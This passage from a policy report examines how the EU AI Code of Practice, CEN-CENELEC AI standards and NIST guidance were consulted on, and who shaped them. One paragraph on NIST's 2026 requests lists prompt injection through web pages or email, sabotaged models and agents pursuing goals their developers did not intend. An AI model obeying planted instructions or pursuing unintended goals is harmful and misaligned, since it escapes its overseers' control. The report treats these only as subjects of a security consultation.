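The survey forms also limited what participants could tell the chairs. On the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked respondents to rate every measure on a four-step scale, from removing it entirely to "close to where it needs to be". A publisher who wanted a stricter copyright measure and a developer who wanted a looser one would both have ticked the box for substantial editing. The ratings could show that a measure was unpopular, but the chairs had to read the comments to learn whether people wanted it stricter or looser. The comment boxes allowed 2,000 characters on transparency and copyright but only 500 on the sections about systemic risk.

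Five questions in the section on transparency were only for model providers. One covered which items of documentation would be most burdensome for them, and another covered which items they would rather not see made public. These were sensible questions, since only providers knew the answers, but they let providers report the burden of a measure item by item, which other respondents could not do in that section.

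The Office promised to keep responses confidential. This protects companies that describe their internal practices, but it means outsiders cannot match a change in the text to the request behind it. For example, readers could see that the chairs had dropped key performance indicators, or measurable targets, but not who had asked for this. The form for the first draft asked respondents which indicators they would add to each measure. The second draft contained some preliminary indicators. The third had none, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final Code, saying they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

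### Who could talk to the chairs

Model providers could attend everything the other participants attended, and also had workshops with the chairs in every round. The Commission openly said this was because providers were the Code's "main addressees". Article 56 supports this, since it gives providers a more direct role.

Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the other participants had much less room to speak. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted on one another's. The Office normally took the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, described meetings with no chat function, where participants could respond to speakers only with emojis. According to the Commission, participants could give verbal feedback and put questions to the chairs. Both descriptions may be accurate, because participants could apply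 for speaking slots, but the deadline sometimes fell before the document under discussion had come out.

Participants did not know who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards. A large company with a policy team can work around this more easily than a charity with one person following the whole process, because that person needs allies to share the reading.

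In December 2024 the Commission promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with all plenary participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it did not. If they are right, the Office failed to provide the one safeguard that would have let other participants respond to what providers told the chairs.

Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. At that point, according to van der Geest, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the extra workshops, for civil society and for companies that build on others' models, as a way to allow "more targeted interactions". Providers had been having such interactions since 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was available.

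### Google's complaint and the Commission's defence

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, went further and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", although the AI Office had picked independent experts to chair them.

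Google had a point that providers were outnumbered. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the firms invited to the provider workshops, so there were only thirty-odd providers among nearly 400 organisations. In a plenary where participants voted on which questions to take, providers could lose every vote. But the chairs were not bound by votes, and companies could explain in detail at the provider workshops what they would and would not accept.

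Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's web page, which describes workshops for providers in addition to the plenary.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, offered a better defence when Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed him. He said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require. One could add that the chairs needed to know whether a measure was technically possible, and that companies will discuss this more freely without their critics and rivals' customers listening. These reasons justify holding the workshops,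 but not withholding the minutes or waiting until the last round to meet civil society.

The investigation was published in April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and still hoped to influence the final text. It draws on interviews, several of them anonymous, and confidential lobby papers by Google, Microsoft and others. The claim about unequal access is well supported, because the Commission's own pages confirm the main facts and named participants describe the rest. The claims about missing minutes and avoided questions come from anonymous sources. The lobby papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but they cannot show why the chairs changed a clause.

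The papers also show companies working outside the consultation, where those with access to a ministry could keep pressing their case after an unfavourable survey response. Google and Microsoft had sent their own papers to member states, whose representatives sit on the AI Board and would assess the Code. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, wrote to a Swedish ministry. In April 2025, after the last survey had closed, the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. By late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, had accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting came to an end.

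The Code was voluntary and would have been worth little without the large developers' signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist said early on that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. An anonymous civil society representative thought the chairs would give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Non-commercial participants could not make a similar threat. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the Code went ahead without it. Meta eventually refused to sign, which suggests that its threat was genuine and that the chairs did not give it everything it wanted.

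### The consultants who handled the comments

External consultants helped the AI Office run the process. MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* reported that they would manage the drafting. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants managed stakeholders, handled communications and prepared meetings by collecting questions. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. The chairs had hundreds of responses and three weeks to revise a draft, so whoever wrote the summaries had some influence over what they noticed.

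All three organisations had ties to model providers:

- Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office.
- Intellera had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
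- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was not illegal but might be problematic from a democratic point of view. Nobody has produced evidence that a consultant distorted a summary, but the responses were confidential, so outsiders could not have checked.

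In May 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions and can recommend remedies but cannot cancel a contract. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera. It relied on the Commission's tender documents, which barred bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their performance of the contract.

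A complaint of this kind had had an effect before. The Commission had hired a consultancy specialised in competition law to study EU merger policy, but ended the contract during the Ombudsman's inquiry because people might have seen the results as biased. The European Ombudsman (2023) closed that case without a ruling. The complaint about the Code came after the last survey, when the consultants would already have done most of their work on the comments, and the Code was published about two months later.

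No decision on the complaint about how the Office handled the comments appears to be public. In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, described three continuing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, none of them about the consultants. One was about the content of the Code. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* dates it to 19 February 2026 and traces it to a complaint by a member of the European Parliament that the Code exempts providers in some circumstances from recording how much energy they use to develop a model, although the Act requires them to keep that information. Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages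 Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

### Copyright, draft by draft

The copyright rules show most clearly how the Code's text changed. EU law allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining, which includes collecting training data, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not reserved their rights. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting those reservations. The Code was meant to spell out what such a policy involves. BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. An anonymous source at a non-profit said that industry's resistance to external evaluation or risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

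The first draft had three copyright measures with twelve sub-measures. These included a commitment not to crawl piracy websites, a duty to respect robots.txt (a file listing the parts of a website that automated crawlers should not visit), and documentation of data sources and authorisations. By the third draft, the copyright chapter had shrunk to one commitment with six measures. The Commission described this as keeping the core measures of the second draft "in a simplified and clearer form".

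Corporate Europe Observatory compared the wording of the second and third drafts and found that the changes went beyond simplification. Under the second draft, providers were to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from third parties. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof by making them prove their compliance. In the third draft, providers only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets. The investigators also found that the second draft prohibited infringing uses of a model, while the third called for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

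The investigation stopped there, because the final Code was still more than two months away. The final text moved in both directions.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent it, and a ban on infringing uses in the provider's terms |

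The final Code dropped the measure on datasets entirely, which is what Google and Microsoft had asked for. Its measures on lawful access and rights reservations apply when a provider crawls the web, but not when it downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books. The campaign group Open Future had already pointed out this gap in the third draft. Copyright law still applies to such downloads, but signing the Code adds no further obligation.

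The final Code is stricter about model output than the third draft. Providers now commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that prevent their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, whereas the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts. Someone evidently persuaded the chairs to tighten this measure between March and July. It may have been the rightsholders, but the record does not show who it was. A reader who knew only the investigation would wrongly conclude that the whole copyright chapter got steadily weaker.

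CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, complained on the day the Code was published that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Yet the final Code reflects one of the industry's main arguments, that the drafts went beyond the Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, quotes a passage that presents the Code as help with existing obligations "without creating new ones".

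The rightsholders' most important demand was outside the scope of the Code. Nina George of the European Writers Council wanted "full title-by-title transparency" about the works in the training data, without which authors can hardly tell whether a developer has ignored their reservation of rights. The Act deals with this in a separate provision, Article 53(1)(d), which requires a public summary of training content. The AI Office wrote the template for that summary itself and told respondents to the first survey that the survey did not cover the subject. Participants in the Code could comment on the Office's preliminary ideas for the template until 31 January 2025. The template that the Commission published that July asks providers to name large datasets and the web domains they scraped most, but not individual works.

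### The guidelines and the code on AI-generated content

The AI Office consulted differently on its guidelines for general-purpose models. The guidelines set out who has to comply: what counts as a general-purpose model, when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, and which open-source models are exempt. The Commission wrote the text itself. In April 2025 it published its preliminary approach and invited comments for a month, without chairs, working groups or provider workshops. It published the guidelines on 18 July.

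A single round of consultation was enough to change which models are presumed to be general-purpose. Under the preliminary approach, a model would have been presumed general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its developer had used more than 10^22 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. The final guidelines raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^23, which excludes many smaller models. As with the ICO's consultation on web scraping, outsiders had the most effect where the regulator asked them about a specific factual judgement.

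The Commission opened this consultation three weeks after the last survey on the Code had closed. Smaller companies had therefore commented on three drafts of the Code without knowing for certain whether it would apply to them, with only a set of questions and answers from the AI Office as guidance.

The Office avoided this problem with its next code, on marking AI-generated content, by consulting on the guidelines and the code together from September 2025. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that machines can detect it, and requires those who use the systems to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Independent experts again led the drafting, but in two working groups, one for each set of duties. This gave the news organisations, broadcasters and advertisers that publish such content a group devoted to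 their own obligations, whereas companies that build on general-purpose models had been a secondary audience in the earlier process.

The timetable was shorter too. The kick-off meeting was on 5 November 2025 and the first draft came out on 17 December. The Office planned only one more draft, for March 2026, before a final text in June. Fewer rounds give small organisations less to read, but also fewer chances to see how the drafters understood their comments.

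## How do standards bodies consult, and who sits at the table?

The Code gave developers of general-purpose models something to follow while no standards existed for those models. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write. Commission officials can request a standard, sit in on the meetings and reject the result, but they do not draft it.

Since 1985, the EU has written product laws that state essential requirements and leave the technical detail, such as how flammable a toy may be, to standards. The AI Act extends this method to fundamental rights, which is harder. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure for how much bias is acceptable. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asks how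 anyone can "technically translate human rights into standards".

### From request to Official Journal

The Commission first drafts a request for standards. CEN and CENELEC then convene a temporary group to comment on the draft. The group includes their national members, partner organisations and representatives of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC. In May 2023, the Commission requested AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It amended the request in 2025, once the Act was law.

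The work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021. Experts in its five working groups write the text, speaking for themselves and their employers. Delegations from national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, France's AFNOR and the UK's BSI, make strategic decisions and vote. Each national body has a "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21's work and decides the national position.

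A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone may comment and the national members vote. Depending on the result, CEN and CENELEC either publish the standard or revise it and hold a formal vote, which lasts eight weeks, according to CENELEC's *Formal Vote*. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

| Stage | Who decides | What an outsider can do | What happens to the comment |
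|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission; CEN and CENELEC accept or refuse | Work through one of four EU-funded bodies that the Commission consults | The Commission weighs it |
| Drafting | Working-group experts, by consensus | Join a national committee, sometimes for a fee | The group discusses it in private |
| Public enquiry | National members | Send comments to the national standards body | The national body collates it and JTC 21 analyses it |
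| Formal vote | National members, by weighted vote | Nothing directly; the four funded bodies can submit a formal Opinion | The committee must consider the Opinion and reply |
| Citation | The Commission | Persuade a member state or the European Parliament to object | The Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation |

The public can comment on a complete text only at the enquiry stage, and those comments go through CEN's national members. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, each member should collect and balance the opinions of industry, authorities and civil society in its country, but only the member votes. Spain's committee may therefore include a Spanish charity's objection in the position it sends to JTC 21, or decide that other Spanish views outweigh it.

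CEN's firmest duties to reply to comments are to institutions. In its report to the Commission for 2025, CEN said it had answered every comment from the Commission and other standards bodies, but it did not say how many public comments it had answered. The public also normally comments on only one draft, while JTC 21's members see successive versions, so the process is iterative only for members.

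The first AI standard to finish this process was EN 18286, on quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its AI in line with the law. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out for enquiry in October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC announced publication in July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission's decision citing the standard followed in October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

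An outsider could find out what the enquiry changed by buying both versions and comparing them. DIN (2026) sells the German edition of the draft from €149.80. The reasons for the changes are harder to find out, because CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating bodies.

### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's membership, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's names or employers without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 people. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference biographies.

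| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not in these groups | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory gives the number of people in the first four groups, and the last row is the rest of the 143. More than half the corporate representatives were from European companies, but most of those companies had one person each, while Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees.

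The method depends on what people say about themselves online, and the researchers could not confirm every claim. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts took part, so the list missed at least 57. The researchers saw no reason to assume that one group advertises its membership more than another, but consultants may well do so because they look for clients on LinkedIn.

A later survey appears to contradict the count. In March 2025 JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders cannot check the response rate or the definitions.

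The two results may be closer than they look. If all 29 unclassified people in Corporate Europe Observatory's list worked for public authorities or other non-commercial bodies, the non-corporate share would be 45%. If some of the 24 consultants also called themselves independent in the survey, that share would pass half with no change in the committee's membership. The disagreement may therefore be about whether a self-employed consultant counts as independent. That depends on who pays the consultant, which consultants do not have to disclose. Neither source shows that civil society alone comes near half.

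Head counts are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national committee told the investigators that about twenty people there keep track of AI standards and at most five write them. Multinationals can join a national body wherever they have a branch, and one expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and all had the same line manager.

The national committees that publish their membership have a similar makeup. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, so this does not give Microsoft three votes.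 But they choose which points to press and when to ask questions, and several insiders considered that the more important kind of influence.

### The funded seats

EU law is meant to correct the imbalance. Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation, requires standards bodies to encourage small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers to participate. Annex III sets the criteria for one European organisation to represent each interest, and the EU pays these organisations to take part.

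| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant a year | CEN groups open to it in 2025 | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 215 | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | 236 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 58 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | 212 | Convenes the group that wrote EN 18286 |

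The grants cover all standardisation, from toys to cement. ANEC's grant comes to about €6,400 for each CEN group open to it, and less if CENELEC's groups are counted too. Companies that send staff to JTC 21 can treat the cost as part of developing a product.

None of the four can vote on a standard, but each can submit a formal Opinion at the enquiry and voting stages. The committee has to consider the Opinion and send feedback, particularly if the Opinion is unfavourable. CEN received 57 Opinions on all subjects in 2025, of which 15 were unfavourable. The rules therefore require feedback to these bodies, at least, though the public cannot see it.

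The funded bodies have had less success changing the rules themselves. In December 2022 they proposed that CEN and CENELEC define subjects that standards must not cover, including fundamental human rights. As of August 2024, neither had addressed the proposal, as far as ETUC (2024) knew. In a February 2024 letter, ETUC and its partners also objected to plans to let the technical boards, which oversee the committees, make decisions in members-only sessions.

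Civil society groups have a better record inside JTC 21. ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were strengthening protections in the working groups, where arguments can matter more than votes. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, was more cautious and wanted to see what survived the voting.

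### The case for letting industry write

The Commission defends the balance on practical grounds. Turning a legal duty into a test an engineer can run takes people who have built AI systems, and most of them work for companies. Private firms are also the standards' main users, and a standard they cannot apply protects nobody, because they may choose another way to show compliance.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied, correctly, that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. However, the campaigners also asked for less drastic measures that would not exclude any engineers, such as publishing members' affiliations and making consultants name their clients.

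The Commission said that it holds no list of experts' affiliations, because CEN-CENELEC's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Court of Justice's 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* ruling requires public access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission concluded that the ruling covers neither drafts nor minutes, since a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, the public has a right to see a standard only once it is too late to influence it.

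In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November with *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finding no maladministration because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard and is working to bring in more civil society. She still suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more openness, but CEN and CENELEC do not have to follow her suggestions.

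### The committee behind the committee

When JTC 21 began its work, SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC, was already writing global AI standards. Agreements between the European and international bodies give international work priority where it meets European legal needs. Adopting international standards is normal practice, and by the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions. More than a third of the AI standards that JTC 21 had under way in autumn 2024 closely resembled ISO-IEC texts.

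Insiders say large technology companies are more dominant in SC 42 than in JTC 21. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 when Corporate Europe Observatory investigated. Six of the seven relevant ISO-IEC standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. The funded European bodies have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and Dornier said that following both the European and international committees would mean doubling their resources.

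The main test of SC 42's influence was ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 described a big push from large US companies to use it for the AI Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and also edited the matching item at JTC 21.

In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. The AI Act, by contrast, is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping what fitted and writing the rest, to produce EN 18286.

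Industry influence therefore set the starting point but not the outcome. ISO/IEC 42001 did not become European law by default because the legal text defined risk differently and the Commission was willing to apply that text. Public comment could not have stopped the standard from becoming law, because the dispute took place before there was a draft. The dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

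### Late standards and postponed rules

Under the original AI Act, most rules for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. Companies expected harmonised standards well before then. When the standards bodies missed their second deadline, in August 2025, providers facing the 2026 date had less than a year left and no harmonised standards to follow.

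CEN and CENELEC announced measures in October 2025 to speed up their work on the standards. A small group of experts could finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed enquiry could be published without a formal vote. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

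Legislators postponed the rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives the late standards as one of its reasons, according to the European Parliament's research service. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) records that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The rules for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and education now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months late, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year late. In October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only requested standard to have reached the Official Journal.

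Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at ISO, but there is no proof in the record. The delay over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with that suspicion, but also with an honest disagreement about whether a standard written before the Act could meet its needs. A dozen officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 found requirements at the wrong level of detail and standards that did not fit together, which suggests that the task itself was hard. Small companies had little to gain from delay, since they depend most on a standard to tell them what the law requires.

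Whatever caused the delay, the arrangement gives companies a weak incentive to finish the standards. Some of the people writing them work for firms that the rules will bind, and legislators postponed the rules when the standards were late. Participants can therefore delay the law by letting the consultation run over, an influence that counting comments doesn't measure.

### NIST: drafts that anyone can read

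In the United States, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, write the guidance themselves. NIST posts drafts online for free, publishes the comments it receives and revises the text, without a vote by national delegations. Following the guidance is voluntary and creates no presumption of compliance with any law, so the exact wording matters less than in a harmonised standard.

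NIST set the pattern for consultation on AI with its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress ordered in a 2020 law. The agency asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and released full drafts in March and August 2022. Over 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments before the final version came out in January 2023. The framework sets out how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan prompted the next big revision in July 2025 by calling on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's published comments do not show the reason for that instruction, and commenters had no power to stop it.

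NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, deals directly with frontier risk. A dual-use foundation model is a powerful general model that someone could use to cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks with its help. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required guidelines on such models. NIST's new US AI Safety Institute published the first draft on 26 July 2024 and accepted comments for 45 days.

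The first draft set seven objectives for developers: to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, deal with it before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about what they had done. The draft focused on companies that build foundation models and described a general method without working through particular threats.

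The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025 and said that feedback from more than 70 experts had shaped it. It highlighted changes in five areas:

- **Supply chain.** The second draft addresses other organisations besides the original developer, since a company that hosts or adapts a model can also prevent misuse.
- **Particular threats.** New appendices apply the general method to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks.
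- **Evaluation.** The draft gives more detail on how to test whether a model would help a malicious user.
- **Marginal risk.** It puts more weight on comparing a model with what people can already do without it.
- **Open models.** It explains how developers who release their weights can apply the practices.

The last two changes addressed a long-running complaint. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off users, but one that has released the weights can do neither, so the first draft's advice on responding to misuse suited closed models better. Supporters of open models also wanted regulators to count only the danger a model adds beyond that of search engines, textbooks and other models. NTIA had taken that approach in its report on open weights, after the 2024 consultation described earlier.

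Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, because it stops regulators from blaming a model for information that is already in libraries. But the baseline shifts with each release, so if each new model is only slightly more useful to an attacker than the last, every one can pass while the total danger keeps growing. So commenters who worry about frontier risk got threat-specific appendices they could use, but also a test that may make some of those threats look smaller.

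President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. Comments stayed open until 15 March, although the order that had required the guidelines was no longer in force. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The guidelines lost their mandate despite a clear procedure and public drafts, while JTC 21 still had a regulation behind it despite its secrecy.

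NIST has focused its 2026 consultations on AI agents, and it begins them by asking questions. In January CAISI published a request for information on securing agents, with comments due by 9 March. CAISI asked about attackers who hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, and about models that someone has sabotaged. It also asked about agents that cause harm without any attacker, by pursuing a goal their developers did not intend. In February NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how an organisation should identify agents and control what they may do, and took comments until 2 April. CAISI launched an initiative on agent standards the same month.

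These requests resemble the ICO's call for evidence on agents, which came nine months after CAISI's, but they cover more than personal data. CAISI treats an agent that pursues the wrong goal as a security problem, so comments on loss of control fall within its remit. But it cannot require companies to follow the resulting guidance.

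## Who responds, and how are the responses summarised?

NIST and many other public bodies publish the comments they receive, so outsiders can count who wrote them and compare the official summary with the originals. Aaronson and Moreno did this for the three consultations they compared: Australia's, Colombia's and one on open model weights by the US agency NTIA.

### Who answered

The researchers listed the respondents and grouped them by how they described themselves or their organisations. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) had first removed duplicates from the American comments. The column for Australia covers only published submissions.

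| Respondents | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) |
| Firms | 106 (24%) | 30 (9%) |
| Research institutions and think tanks | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) |
| Non-profits | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) |
| Business associations | 30 (7%) | 9 (3%) |
| Government | 5 (1%) | 0 |
| Other | 14 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Total | 447 | 326 |

These counts come from the tables in *Lost in Translation*, and the percentages are calculated from them. In the text, Aaronson and Moreno put business associations at 14.3% of Australia's submissions, although 30 out of 447 is under 7%. They also report 81 anonymous individuals for Australia, which is the American figure; their table has 47. The table's counts add up to 447, so they are safer to use.

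Colombia's respondent categories are not directly comparable with those in the US. Its 73 respondents included 42 from academia, 18 from the private sector, eight from public bodies, three from civil society and one listed as an individual. Because the form barely recorded affiliation, a professor writing in a private capacity was counted under academia, whereas the US would probably have counted them as an individual.

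The American figures also change a great deal depending on whether individuals are counted. Firms and business associations together sent only 12% of all comments, but 39 of the 85 (46%) that did not come from individuals. An official could truthfully report either that three quarters of the comments came from individuals or that nearly half of the organisations represented business, and the two reports would give a minister different impressions.

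NTIA had already run a larger consultation in 2023 on how to hold AI developers accountable through audits, assessments and similar checks. NTIA (2023) first reported roughly 1,447 comments. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), gives over 1,440 unique comments, about 1,250 from individuals and 175 from organisations. Imbue's independent count, in *Where are the good policy ideas?*, was similar, with 1,262 individuals, 83 companies and industry groups, 76 non-profits and 27 academic groups.

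| Consultation | Individuals' share of all responses | Business share of all responses | Business share of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, accountability, 2023 | 87% | 6% | 48% |
| Australia, 2023 | 36% | 30% | 48% |
| NTIA, open weights, 2024 | 74% | 12% | 46% |

Across the three consultations, individuals' share of the responses varied widely, but business made up nearly the same share of the organisations each time. One plausible reason is that public interest depends on the subject and the news, while organisations that follow AI policy professionally respond every time. Three consultations are too few to establish a general pattern, especially as the same agency ran two of them.

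The individuals who respond are not representative of the public either. Many of those who answered NTIA in 2024 were engineers, computer scientists, artists or teachers with a direct stake in the outcome. About a third of the individuals, 81 people, were anonymous, and four of the individual comments came from outside the United States. Most supported openly released models. Yet in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, which Aaronson cites, only 23% supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47% opposed it. The word "powerful" may have made the poll's respondents more cautious, but it is unlikely to explain such a wide gap by itself.

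### What respondents heard back

NTIA put 52 questions to the public in 2024, and most respondents answered one or two. According to Aaronson, NTIA's report to the White House that July barely referred to the comments. When she asked to interview the staff who had run the consultation, NTIA arranged a meeting and then cancelled it.

In Colombia, officials released a draft roadmap for adopting AI two days before the consultation opened, left the form open for just over a week, and published the final version six days after it closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and worked the relevant ones into the text. The researchers found that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

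Australia did better with its interim response, published in January 2024, which linked concerns to actions. One action was a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, which officials set up after submitters asked for specialist oversight. The response discussed named submissions, including those from Salesforce and the Insurance Council of Australia, and one from an anonymous individual. But it did not name participants in the live events, which had 549 attendances, more than the number of written submissions.

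Aaronson and Moreno rated the three governments on a version of the IAP2 spectrum with two extra levels, "acknowledge" and "responsive". All three reached "acknowledge" but not "responsive", because none had really changed its policy after hearing the comments. That seems a little harsh on Australia, whose officials traced at least one decision to the submissions. This is part of a feedback loop, even though the policy as a whole stayed much the same.

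### One pile of comments, several pictures

The largest US consultation on AI policy in this group was on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas in February 2025 and published 10,068 responses that April. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the federal page that hosts them, officials had removed duplicates, off-topic responses, and sensitive material.

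In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) cleaned the text of these letters and analysed it using word counts and topic modelling, in which software finds clusters of words that tend to occur together and treats each cluster as a topic. They then compared the topics raised by different groups, including individuals, academia and the private sector, with those in the final plan.

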